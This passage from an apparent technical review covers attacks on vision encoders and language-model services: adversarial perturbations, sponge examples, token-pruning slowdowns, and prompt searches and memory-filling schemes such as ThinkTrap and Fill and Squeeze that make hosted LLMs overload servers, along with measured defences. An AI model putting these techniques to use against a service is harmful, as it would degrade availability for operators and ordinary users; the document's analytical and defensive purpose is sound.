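The image encoders had almost no resistance to attack in their released form. Larger ones did slightly better, but not enough to be useful under attack. The most recent encoders tested, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, date from 2023, and newer ones may perform differently.

Adversarial training, which recovered much of the accuracy lost to Contrastive Poisoning, also helps against altered inputs, but it again lowers clean accuracy. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an existing method, Gen-AF, that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. For a service that rarely faces attacks, that loss would outweigh the gain.

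Their own defence, ZePAD, is designed to avoid this loss by using three encoders. Two are public encoders with additional adversarial training, and the third is trained only on the user's clean images. The system gives more weight to whichever is more confident about an image. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 93.57%, compared with 93.34% for the ordinary encoders. On photographs of house numbers, it rose from 66.41% to 94.59%, probably because ZePAD's encoders had been trained on such photographs, which are very unlike the public encoders' original data. Accuracy under attack rose by more than 70 percentage points in the best cases. But if the encoders are similar in size, ZePAD does about three times as much computation per image as a single encoder.

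Certified smoothing offers a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p of being chosen for a noisy copy, no perturbation smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Pulfer and colleagues suggest this defence but do not test it.

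With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a size of 1.16. The distortion that Pulfer and colleagues used has a size of about 3.9 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Covering it would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.7, which is more than the full range from black to white and would hide the picture. Weaker noise might still stop many attacks, but without a guarantee, and it would remove detail that the classifier needs for clean images.

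Organisations can also fine-tune a public encoder and keep the new parameters private. Pulfer and colleagues tested this by attacking fine-tuned encoders with images made using the public originals. When they retrained all the parameters on ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 84.5% to 92.4%, compared with 0.2% to 9.9% without fine-tuning. LoRA, which uses fewer resources and trains only a small set of added parameters, gave little protection, with accuracy between 10.4% and 15.6%.

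But full fine-tuning does not always help. When Lei and colleagues tested the targeted attack on encoders fully fine-tuned on STL-10, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet, it still succeeded on 84% to 100% of images, depending on the encoder. They explain that the parameters had barely changed, so the private encoder remained close to the public one. An organisation would therefore need to test its fine-tuned encoder against altered images made on the original to find out whether it was protected. Full fine-tuning also leaves each application with a separate encoder to store and run, which loses much of the saving from sharing one.

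## Inputs that make an efficient vision encoder do its full work

A standard vision encoder does almost exactly the same amount of work for every image of a given size. A small vision transformer, for example, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 197 tokens, including the class token, and passes them all through 12 blocks of layers. This takes about 4.6 billion arithmetic operations, whether the picture shows a crowded street or a blank wall. An image altered to ruin the encoder's features takes no longer to process.

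An image's content affects how much work it takes to process only when the chip or model can skip work on some images. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and some models drop unimportant patches or stop early when the answer seems clear. An attacker can craft images that prevent these savings, but can't raise the work much above what every image would need without them. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, likewise notes that the network's maximum energy consumption limits such attacks. Text generation has no comparable fixed amount of work, so attackers can increase it far more.

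### Hardware that skips zeros

Many image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some chips save time and energy by skipping it. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Sponge Examples* (2020) that an attacker can undo this saving with a sponge example, an input designed to use as much energy or time as possible. For images, such an input leaves few zeros inside the network.

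An attacker can make such an input in two ways. The first starts with a pool of random images, then repeatedly mixes those that produce the fewest zero activations and adds some noise. It can work from measurements of time or energy alone. The second requires the model's parameters and follows the gradient towards larger activations.

The abstract of *Sponge Examples*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that energy use increased by a factor of 10 to 200 across vision and language models. The large increases come from language models. Schneier's *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks* quotes the researchers, who describe slowdowns of over 100 times in language systems as their "most spectacular results".

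The effect on images is small. Müller and Quiring (2024) repeated both attacks on seven image classifiers in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. In ResNet-18, 59.2% of the values after ReLU were non-zero for ordinary photographs and about 67% for sponge examples, an increase of roughly 14%. Even an image that left no zeros would have raised the number of non-zero values by only 69%.

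Müller and Quiring also noticed that the sponge examples had large areas of even colour and found that almost blank images worked about as well. They drew every pixel from a narrow range around one shade, which raised the non-zero share in ResNet-18 to 71.0%. These images beat both older attacks on three of the seven networks and came within 2.6 percentage points of the better attack on the other four. A sponge example took from 23 minutes to more than two hours to compute, while a plain image took almost no time.

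Plain images work because of the step before ReLU, called batch normalisation, which rescales each value x. The result is positive, and so survives ReLU, if

x > μ − β√(v + ε) ÷ γ

where μ and v are the mean and variance recorded during training, β and γ are learned numbers, and ε is a tiny constant. In the networks tested, this threshold was more often negative than positive. Suppose it is −0.1. A textured picture might produce values spread evenly between −1 and 1, of which 55% exceed the threshold. A blank picture gives the network's pattern detectors nothing to respond to, so nearly all its values are close to zero and nearly all of them pass.

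Attackers can also build the extra cost into the model. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, trained models to produce few zeros on every input by minimising

Σ L(x, y) − λ Σ E(x)

The first sum is the ordinary training loss over all the data. The second runs over the examples the attacker controls, and λ sets the strength of the attack. E(x) is roughly the number of non-zero activations, and each activation φ adds φ² ÷ (φ² + σ) to it. If σ is 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds nothing and one of 0.1 adds 0.99. The activations therefore need to be only slightly above zero, so the model can still make accurate predictions.

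Cinà and colleagues tested two networks on three datasets, using a simulator of a zero-skipping chip. The stronger version of the attack raised energy use by 22% to 57%, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 points. In the worst case, the attack raised a face classifier's energy use from 62.7% to 98.4% of what it would have been without zero-skipping, almost eliminating the chip's advantage.

This increase applies to every request, including those from ordinary users. If processing time rose by the same 57%, a service running at 70% of capacity would need 110%. But the attacker has to control part of the training computation, for example as a contractor hired to train the model. Uploading pictures to the web would not be enough. The owner can repair the model by training it further with the sign of the second term reversed, which takes more computation.

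None of this affects a server that doesn't skip zeros. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering vision, language and driving systems, reports that ordinary software for graphics processors generally doesn't skip them. Most vision transformers also use the activation function GELU instead of ReLU. GELU almost never outputs an exact zero, so the results for ReLU networks probably don't carry over to these models.

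### How a model decides what to skip

Early-exit networks have extra classifiers partway through. If one of them classifies an image with enough confidence, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. DeepSloth, an attack by Hong and colleagues, makes small changes to an image that keep these classifiers' confidence low, so the image goes through every layer. Dumitras, one of the researchers, says in The Daily Swig's *DoS-style attacks can slow deep neural networks to a crawl* that early exits can halve a model's energy use. He says the attack can wipe out that saving for any input, which would be an amplification factor of about 2.

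Vision transformers more often save work by token pruning, which drops patches that seem unimportant. Researchers have mainly attacked three methods.

A-ViT gives each token a halting score between 0 and 1 in every block, calculated from the first number in the token's features. It adds up the scores and drops the token once the total is almost 1. A patch of plain sky that scores 0.25 in each block is dropped after four blocks. If an attacker can lower its score to 0.05 in each block, the total after all 12 blocks is 0.6, so the model processes the patch in every block.

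Adaptive Token Sampling (ATS) gives patch j the score

Sⱼ = aⱼ‖vⱼ‖ ÷ Σᵢ aᵢ‖vᵢ‖

where aⱼ is the attention from the class token to the patch and ‖vⱼ‖ is the size of the information the patch would contribute. The scores add up to 1, so they can be laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1. ATS places evenly spaced points on the line and keeps every patch that a point lands on. Suppose four patches have scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the points are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Three points land on the first patch and one on the third, so ATS keeps two patches. If all four scores were 0.25, each patch would get one point and ATS would keep them all. The attacker therefore tries to make the scores equal.

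AdaViT has a small decision network before each block that selects which patches and which parts of the block to use. The attacker tries to make these networks select everything.

All three methods are vulnerable because their scores change smoothly with the pixels. An attacker who has the parameters can therefore calculate which pixel changes will raise or lower the scores.

### A sticker for every image and noise for one

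In *SlowFormer*, Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues designed a single square pattern that increases the computation needed to process any image it is pasted onto. The pattern measures 64 by 64 pixels and covers about 8% of the image. During training, they pasted the pattern onto images and adjusted it to increase the computation. For A-ViT, they reversed the sign of the training terms that had taught the model to drop tokens early.

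Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, calculated faint noise separately for each image. The noise could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255, twice the limit in most of the attacks on features. They optimised it to make the encoder keep tokens while preserving the original prediction, so an operator who monitored only the labels would notice little.

The table shows results for small vision transformers with a maximum of 4.6 billion operations. The two papers used different test images, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

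| Attack and pruning method | Operations before (billions) | Operations after (billions) | Amplification factor | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFormer, A-ViT | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.24 | 78.8 | 2.3 |
| SlowFormer, ATS | 3.1 | 4.0 | 1.29 | 79.2 | 1.0 |
| SlowFormer, AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.2 | 1.42 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| DeSparsify, A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.6 | 1.29 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
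| DeSparsify, ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 1.36 | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| DeSparsify, AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 1.45 | 83.6 | 82.5 |

Both attacks cancelled A-ViT's savings completely. Yehezkel and colleagues attribute this to A-ViT's reliance on a single number per token, which is easy to manipulate. AdaViT resisted better because its decision networks used no patches in three of the 12 blocks even for ordinary images, and the attack couldn't switch those blocks back on.

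The SlowFormer stickers in the table also destroyed accuracy. An attacker who can do that has already made the service useless, so the extra computation adds little further harm. But SlowFormer also describes a sticker that preserved most of the accuracy. On a smaller transformer with A-ViT, it raised computation from 0.87 to 1.23 billion operations, out of a possible 1.26, while accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 68.5%. Another sticker, made without regard to accuracy, covered 2% of the image and eliminated 90% of the savings in computation.

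Stickers designed only to cause wrong labels reduced the model's work instead of increasing it. With ATS, one sticker reduced it from 3.1 to 2.4 billion operations, perhaps because the model attended to the sticker and dropped more of the other patches. Plain images probably reduce work too. In their survey of these attacks, *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) explain that A-ViT drops patches early in pictures with large even areas. A blank picture should therefore require little work from A-ViT, although it requires a lot from a ReLU network on a zero-skipping chip.

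As with attacks on features, noise was less effective when Yehezkel and colleagues used the same pattern on every image. It raised the work with ATS to only 3.31 billion operations, compared with 4.20 billion for noise made separately for each image. The attacks also transferred poorly. Noise made on one transformer and tested on another undid only 9% to 14% of the savings on average. An attacker who can narrow the target down to a list does better. Noise optimised against nine combinations of transformer and pruning method undid 30% to 41%.

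### Operations, time and energy

Yehezkel and colleagues' attack on ATS increased the number of operations by 36%. They report the increase as 74%, but that figure is the share of ATS's savings that the attack eliminated, (4.20 − 3.09) ÷ (4.6 − 3.09).

The effect on running time was smaller still. An ordinary image took 12.8 milliseconds on a graphics processor and an attacked one took 13.8, an increase of 8%. Without any pruning, the same model took 10.9 milliseconds. On this hardware, ATS reduced the number of operations but made the model slower, because choosing which patches to drop took longer than processing them would have. The tested versions of A-ViT and AdaViT only set the dropped tokens to zero and still processed them, so an attack could barely change their running time or energy use.

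Measured energy use with ATS rose by 72%, to about 50% more than the unpruned model used. This measurement looks unreliable, although exceeding the unpruned model is possible in principle because the pruning step itself uses energy, which the ceiling on operations doesn't include. When Yehezkel and colleagues doubled the noise limit, the number of operations rose further, to 4.42 billion, yet energy use was only 25% above normal. On a smaller transformer, an ordinary adversarial attack that slightly reduced the number of operations appeared to raise energy use by 60%. Navaneet and colleagues did not measure power.

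### The bound on a shared service

If pruning saves a share s of an encoder's operations, the amplification factor cannot exceed

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If pruning normally saves 40% of the work, an image that defeats it takes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as much work as a normal image. If 1% of requests contain such images, the total load rises by less than 1% (1 + 0.01 × 0.67 = 1.0067). A service running at 70% of its capacity would become overloaded only if attack images made up about 64% of its requests. With the factor of 1.36 that Yehezkel and colleagues achieved against ATS, the same service would reach only 95% of capacity even if every request contained an attack image.

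The bound is looser when ordinary images are very easy. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures contain little detail even when enlarged, A-ViT cut the work of a small transformer from 1.26 to 0.11 billion operations. SlowFormer raised it to 0.58 billion, 5.3 times as much. At that ratio, attack images would overload the same service if they made up about 10% of requests.

Attacking a server this way is also inefficient. DeSparsify took about 15 seconds to calculate the noise for one image against ATS, and the noise added one millisecond to the victim's computing time. The attacker would have to send the same image about 15,000 times to use as much of the victim's computing time as the image took to prepare. An operator could easily detect the repetition, or store the features after the first request and return them without running the encoder again. One sticker works on many images, so it avoids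 most of this preparation, but its maximum effect is the same.

The bound applies to the encoder but not to everything connected to it. Object detectors, for example, often propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes may need 100 times as many comparisons. Shapira and colleagues found that this step could greatly increase the computation an image requires. A developer can limit it by capping the number of boxes kept for comparison.

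### Batteries, deadlines and cameras

A small amplification factor matters more when the attacker supplies most of the input. A sticker in front of a security camera appears in every frame, so every image from that camera is an attack image. Navaneet and colleagues pasted their stickers digitally, though, and did not test whether a printed one would still work under changes in light, distance and angle.

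The paper's example of the harm is a delivery robot with a 1,200 watt-hour battery that lasts 12 hours, so the robot uses about 100 watts. If an attack added 20 watts, the battery would last 10 hours. The 20-watt figure is based on the assumption that the robot has two processors of nearly 20 watts each, so the attack would have to double the power they use. None of the attacks in the table doubled even the number of operations, and the realistic loss is probably closer to one hour than two.

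Deadlines are a more serious problem because a system can fail suddenly when it misses one. Suppose a camera produces 30 frames per second, which allows 33 milliseconds for each, and the pruned encoder takes 25. If an attack cancels the 40% saving from pruning, each frame takes 42 milliseconds. After ten seconds, the system has received 300 frames that need 12.5 seconds of processing, so it is 2.5 seconds behind unless it discards some. Gu and colleagues point out that whether such an increase is dangerous depends on how much spare time the system has and what it does when a result is late. For example, a robot whose vision is late may stop, which is a loss of availability, or it may keep moving based on an old image and possibly hit someone.

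The largest amplification could occur where a small device handles easy images itself and forwards difficult ones to a server. Yehezkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make easy images look difficult, but they did not test such a system. If a camera normally forwards 5% of its frames, an attack that made it forward all of them would multiply its load on the server by 20, even though neither the camera's model nor the server's would do more than its normal full work on any image. The operator could limit how many frames each camera may forward, which would protect the server but leave the attacked camera without the server's help.

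### Defences against lost savings

The simplest protection is to buy enough capacity to run the unpruned model. Pruning then lowers the electricity bill on ordinary days, and an attack can only take away that saving. An operator can also use savings that are the same for every image, such as permanently removing some of the model's parameters, because changing the input cannot undo them. Goyal and colleagues' survey counts the lack of guaranteed limits on the extra work as a gap in the research, but operators can already use the computation needed for the unpruned model plus the pruning step as a limit.

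Yehezkel and colleagues tested a tighter limit. They measured the average number of tokens that each block kept for ordinary images and made that the maximum. When an image exceeded it, the model kept only the highest-scoring tokens. With ATS, this reduced the work under attack from 4.20 to 3.17 billion operations, almost the normal 3.09 billion. It helped A-ViT less, reducing the work from 4.6 to 3.95 billion. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly with two of the three methods and did not fall with the other. The limit could still reduce accuracy on a minority of complicated images, which need the most tokens, without lowering average accuracy.

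Navaneet and colleagues tried adversarial training against their own sticker. It reduced the encoder's work under attack from 1.26 to 1.01 billion operations, compared with 0.87 billion normally, so the attack still eliminated about a third of the encoder's usual savings.

Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, leave the model alone and clean each image before it enters. MOAT resizes the picture by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and applies JPEG compression. All three steps disturb the precise noise on which DeSparsify depends. Goyal and colleagues tested them on 500 images with ATS and a noise limit of 8/255:

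| Small transformer with ATS | Operations (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.12 | 83.5 |
| Attacked images | 3.98 | 65.1 |
| Attacked images with MOAT | 3.26 | 73.7 |
| Clean images with MOAT | 3.16 | 76.5 |

MOAT cut the extra work from 28% to about 4.5%. It adds only 0.15% to the computation of the unpruned model. Cleaning each image with a diffusion model instead would take about 130 times as much computation as the transformer, far more than any of these attacks could add.

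MOAT's main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, which fell by 7 points for this transformer and by 11.6 points for a smaller one, from 79.0% to 67.4%. For most services, that loss is worse than a 28% increase in work on the few images an attacker sends. Switching off pruning would raise the work on every image by 46%, with almost no change in accuracy. A gentler setting of MOAT kept clean accuracy at 79.1% and still blocked most of the attack.

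MOAT may be useful to someone who can't modify the model, for instance because it came as a sealed component. Goyal and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the random resizing and the rounding in JPEG compression would make it harder to design noise that survives the defence, but they tested only noise made without knowledge of it. They also leave stickers to future work, and a 3-by-3 median filter is unlikely to erase a pattern 64 pixels wide.

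### How many encoders are adaptive

The public encoders that developers commonly share are not adaptive as released. CLIP's transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP all pass every patch through every block, so SlowFormer and DeSparsify would have no computational savings to remove. An encoder that accepts images at their original size does more work on larger ones, but the operator can check the size before processing and set a limit.

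A company can add pruning to an encoder that is already trained. ATS, for example, works with a pre-trained transformer without further training. Companies rarely publish whether the encoders they run use pruning, so it is uncertain how many are exposed. This also makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to know or guess the pruning method. The most likely targets are encoders on phones, drones and cameras, where power is scarce and developers have the strongest reason to save computation.

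## Requests that occupy a hosted language model far longer than normal

A language model can keep generating text until it reaches the operator's length limit, and the wording of a request affects how soon it stops. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can find short inputs that make many models write thousands of tokens, and that ten such requests a minute can bring down a small server. An image encoder, by contrast, does at most a fixed amount of work per picture, so an attacker who defeats its shortcuts can rarely even double that work.

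It is much less clear whether the same inputs would cause problems for a well-run commercial service. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern serving software largely protects other users from one person's long outputs, and that an attacker would do better to target the memory that all requests share.

### Why cost follows length

A language model handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole prompt in a single pass, then generates the reply one token at a time, with another pass for each token. A reply of 10,000 tokens therefore needs about 25 times as many passes as one of 400. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. The provider may hide that text from the user, but the model still generates it token by token, so even a two-line answer can take many passes. A model used only as an encoder stops after the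 first stage, and long outputs can slow it only if it shares hardware with a model that generates text.

Long replies also take up memory. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, and the server saves time by storing partial results for them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. For one request, the cache takes up

2 × L × n × h × d × b

bytes. L is the number of tokens so far, n the number of layers, h the number of parts in each layer that store their own data, d the length of each stored list and b the number of bytes per entry. The 2 is there because the server stores two lists, a key and a value. With 36 layers, 8 parts, lists of 128 entries and two bytes per entry, each token takes about 147 kilobytes. A request with 500 tokens then needs 74 megabytes, and one with 32,768 tokens needs 4.8 gigabytes.

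Small changes in the chance of stopping have a large effect on length. If a model produces the end token with probability q at each step, and the operator's limit is R tokens, the expected length of the reply is

(1 − (1 − q)^R) ÷ q

With a limit of 16,384 tokens, replies average 400 tokens if the model has a constant 1 in 400 chance of ending the reply at each token, and about 8,060 if that chance is 1 in 10,000. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for this average in a lower bound on the length of the replies its attack produces.

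### Finding the inputs from outside

Several earlier attacks directly lowered the probability of the end token, which requires access to the model's parameters or at least its token probabilities. Most commercial services provide neither. ThinkTrap tries to make the model's replies longer and needs access only to the replies themselves.

Searching directly for prompts that produce long replies is hard because a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens for a large Llama model corresponds to more than 400,000 numbers. Li and colleagues instead search over a much shorter list, which a fixed random transformation expands to the full size. Their program converts the result into the nearest tokens in a public model's vocabulary and sends the text to the service. It keeps the prompts that produced the longest replies, generates new ones similar to them and repeats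 the process.

The tests covered eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model labelled GPT-o4 in the paper, with each reply capped at 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, a search using 10,000 tokens in total found an input that produced a reply of the maximum length. On the others, 100,000 tokens were enough. The search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for the OpenAI model.

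These results are less dramatic than they look, because 4,096 tokens is not an extreme length for a reasoning model. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the open reasoning model QwQ-32b averaged 3,956 tokens on ordinary multiple-choice mathematics problems. A budget of 10,000 tokens also covers only two full-length replies, so some searches must have succeeded almost immediately. Strange text may cause long replies from these models with little optimisation.

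An input made for one model usually failed on others. Li and colleagues took inputs designed for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers and tried them on other models. Replies from four other Llama models stayed below 800 tokens. Many replies from models trained on the same DeepSeek answers exceeded 4,096 tokens, even when the underlying model was from a different family. The weakness therefore probably comes from the later training rather than the original model.

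### Ten requests a minute

The average number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. If ten requests arrive per minute, the server has an average of 2.5 in progress when each takes 15 seconds, and 40 when each takes four minutes.

Li and colleagues tested such requests on a server with four consumer graphics cards. Each attack input occupied the model for about four minutes, and delays grew steadily as more arrived. After 80 inputs, the busiest card's memory was nearly full, and many requests failed or timed out. The service then ran slowly until it crashed again. In the worst cases on their private servers, throughput fell to 1% of normal and delays increased a hundredfold.

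The consumer server was very weak, however. It stayed stable when Li and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens but slowed down badly at 256. Ten 256-token replies a minute is only 43 tokens per second, so ten ordinary questions a minute would have overloaded it too. They conclude that length limits are a poor defence because only an impractically low one worked, but the limit had to be that low mainly because the server was so weak. The server also ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library not mainly designed for serving many people at once.

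A second test provides stronger evidence. It used a 70-billion-parameter model running on dedicated serving software and eight data-centre processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Ten attack inputs a minute still overwhelmed the system.

Neither test involved a commercial service. Li and colleagues sent commercial providers only a limited number of trial requests and reported the problem to them in October 2025. At this rate, an attacker would need many accounts to noticeably affect a large provider. If the provider handles 1,000 requests per second, a single attacker sending ten more per minute, each creating 80 times the normal load, would add about 1.3% to its total load, by the formula in the first section.

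### How batching protects other users

Serving software runs many requests through a model together because this uses the hardware far more efficiently than running them singly. Older systems fixed each batch at the start, so short requests had to wait for the longest one. With continuous batching, the scheduler can change the batch after every token, so a waiting request takes the place of each reply as soon as it ends. A very long reply to an attacker occupies one place in the batch, while other requests continue to use the rest.

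Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the harm. If a batch has B places, one attack request delays the first token of another user's reply by an average of at most

T ÷ B

where T is the time the server needs to read the attacker's prompt. If that takes 80 milliseconds and there are 16 places, the extra delay is at most 5 milliseconds, however long the attacker's reply becomes. The limit holds only while the server has free memory and is less than 1 − 1/B busy, which is about 94% for 16 places.

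In tests with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, even when 50% to 75% of requests were malicious. Each later token took about 7% longer, because the processor reads the KV caches of all running requests at every step.

This result is consistent with the collapse of the 70-billion-parameter server. Forty simultaneous long requests could fill the batch or exhaust the memory, and the limit doesn't apply in either case.

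### Filling the shared memory

All the requests on a server share one pool of memory for their KV caches. Wang and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, of which the software could use 90%. The parameters took up about 16 gigabytes, leaving roughly 27 gigabytes for the caches. Six requests of 32,768 tokens, at 4.8 gigabytes each, would fill that space.

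When the pool is nearly full and the scheduler admits requests in order of arrival, the next request may not fit. Every request behind it then has to wait, including short ones that would fit. If the running replies outgrow the pool, the scheduler removes one from the processor and must later reload or recompute its cache, which takes much longer than generating the few tokens that caused the overflow.

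Fill and Squeeze, an attack by Wang and colleagues, exploits both effects. The attacker sends requests that produce long replies until the memory is nearly full, then keeps it there with smaller, cheaper requests. Other users' memory use isn't visible from outside, but the attacker can estimate it from its effect on the pauses between tokens in the attacker's own replies.

The table gives the average wait, in seconds, for the first token. Engorgio suppresses the end token, LoopLLM induces repetition, and ExtendAttack hides extra decoding work inside an ordinary question. The attacker sent all three at fixed intervals, regardless of the server's state.

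| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The strongest attack on Qwen3-8B used 73 requests, at a notional price of 42 cents. Engorgio used 4,613 requests and had no effect on the wait.

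Long outputs can cause an outage if they fill the memory, and careful timing mainly makes such an attack cheaper and more reliable. Wang and colleagues go further than their own figures support when they describe the older attacks as largely ineffective against modern serving systems. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack, one of those older attacks, made users wait more than 13 seconds on its own, longer than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze did.

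Spreading the model over four processors instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and with eight the attack no longer worked. The attack cost 40% less at busy times, when other people's requests had already used much of the memory. The tests used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on the memory each customer could use, and the attacker had trained the method for estimating memory use on matching hardware. An attacker who didn't know what hardware a commercial provider used would find this harder.

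### Differences between models

In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark for comparing how easily attackers can prolong a model's output. Their main measure, the over-generation factor, is the reply's length divided by the model's context window (the amount of text it is designed to handle at once). They trained a small network to write prefixes that prolong the replies of Llama 2 7B, then tried the prefixes on other models.

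The average factor was 2.70 for Phi-3-mini, 2.04 for Llama 2 7B, 1.52 for Pythia 6.9B and 0.50 for the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The prefixes multiplied the length of both Llama 2 models' replies by about 5.6. The chat model's factor was lower because its replies were shorter without the prefixes, so it does not indicate greater resistance. All four models are small and old, so the benchmark is more useful as a method than as a guide to current services.

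Miao and colleagues tested newer models. Their Chatter Attack doesn't try to suppress the end token at thousands of successive steps. It searches for a prefix that makes the reply begin with a short phrase of doubt, keeps the model's attention on that phrase and keeps its later predictions uncertain. A reasoning model then goes over the problem again and again. The table shows the average number of tokens per reply on school-level mathematics problems:

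| Model | How the attacker made the prefix | Ordinary reply | Under attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With the model's parameters | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | With the model's parameters | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32b | With the model's parameters | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Through the hosted service | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | On gpt-oss-20b | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
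| DeepSeek-R1 | On the 7-billion-parameter model | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |

An attack can greatly lengthen the response to an easy question and still use fewer tokens than an ordinary hard request. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 5,980 tokens on unaltered tasks from a benchmark of computer-terminal work, twice as many as on a simple mathematics problem under attack. The attack raised the average for the terminal tasks to 15,316 tokens, only 2.6 times as many. An operator therefore can't identify an attacker by response length alone.

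The closed models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at stopping fruitless reasoning, but they also take on longer tasks, so operators must allow longer replies.

Miao and colleagues also ran the 7-billion-parameter model with vLLM on a single data-centre processor and made 10% of the requests malicious. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4. The wait for the first token increased from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. Generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens per second, so a 400-token answer took 6.6 seconds instead of 5.1. The KV caches filled only 17% of the available memory, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument that long replies do little harm to other users while memory remains free.

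### From an expensive request to an outage

An operator can't predict from the amplification factor alone whether an attack will cause an outage. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues list several properties of the surrounding system that matter as much. One is the attacked stage's share of total response time. If a model accounts for 20% of an application's response time, tripling the model's time lengthens the whole response by only 40%.

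Many of these attacks make the model generate text until it reaches the operator's length limit, so the amplification factor is roughly that limit divided by the length of an ordinary reply. A service with a limit of 32,000 tokens and typical replies of 400 tokens has a potential factor of 80. Lowering the limit to 4,000 reduces the factor to 10 for the same model and attack.

Spare capacity determines how much a given increase in load hurts. In a simple queue with one server and random arrivals, the average response time is proportional to

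1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the server is busy. If an attack doubles ρ from 0.45 to 0.9, the response time becomes 5.5 times as long. If it instead doubles ρ from 0.1 to 0.2, responses take only 12.5% longer.

GateDrain, an attack covered by the survey, shows this effect by making a small device forward far more images than usual to a shared server. Yehezkel and colleagues had suggested this kind of attack but not tried it. GateDrain altered images so that the device forwarded 99.9% of them instead of 46.3%, which raised demand on the server by a factor of 2.16 without any additional requests. In a simulation of a server near its capacity, the 99th-percentile response time of ordinary users became more than ten times as long because their images shared a queue with the attackers'.

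How a system handles overload determines how it fails. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a chain of models in which each model's output determines how much work the next one gets. The operator had limited the number of waiting items, which prevented an endless backlog but did not keep the service usable. Under attack, the system could either try to process everything, slowing from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second, or keep up by discarding 96.7% of its data.

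### Limits on work and limits on results

Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters an expensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. A service that generates a full reply and then shows only the first 500 words has limited the results but already done the work. A limit on the visible answer has the same flaw if it ignores hidden reasoning. To protect the server, a limit must count every token the model generates and stop generation once the request reaches that limit.

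Miao and colleagues measured several defences on their test server. The attacker controlled 20 accounts at five internet addresses, and the black-box version of the Chatter Attack made up 10% of the traffic.

| Defence | Requests in progress | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack without defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens per reply | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
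| Rate limits for each user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Address blocking, one address | 7.4 | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| Address blocking, changing addresses | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| Detection of repetition | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Detection of excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |
| Early termination of suspicious replies | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |

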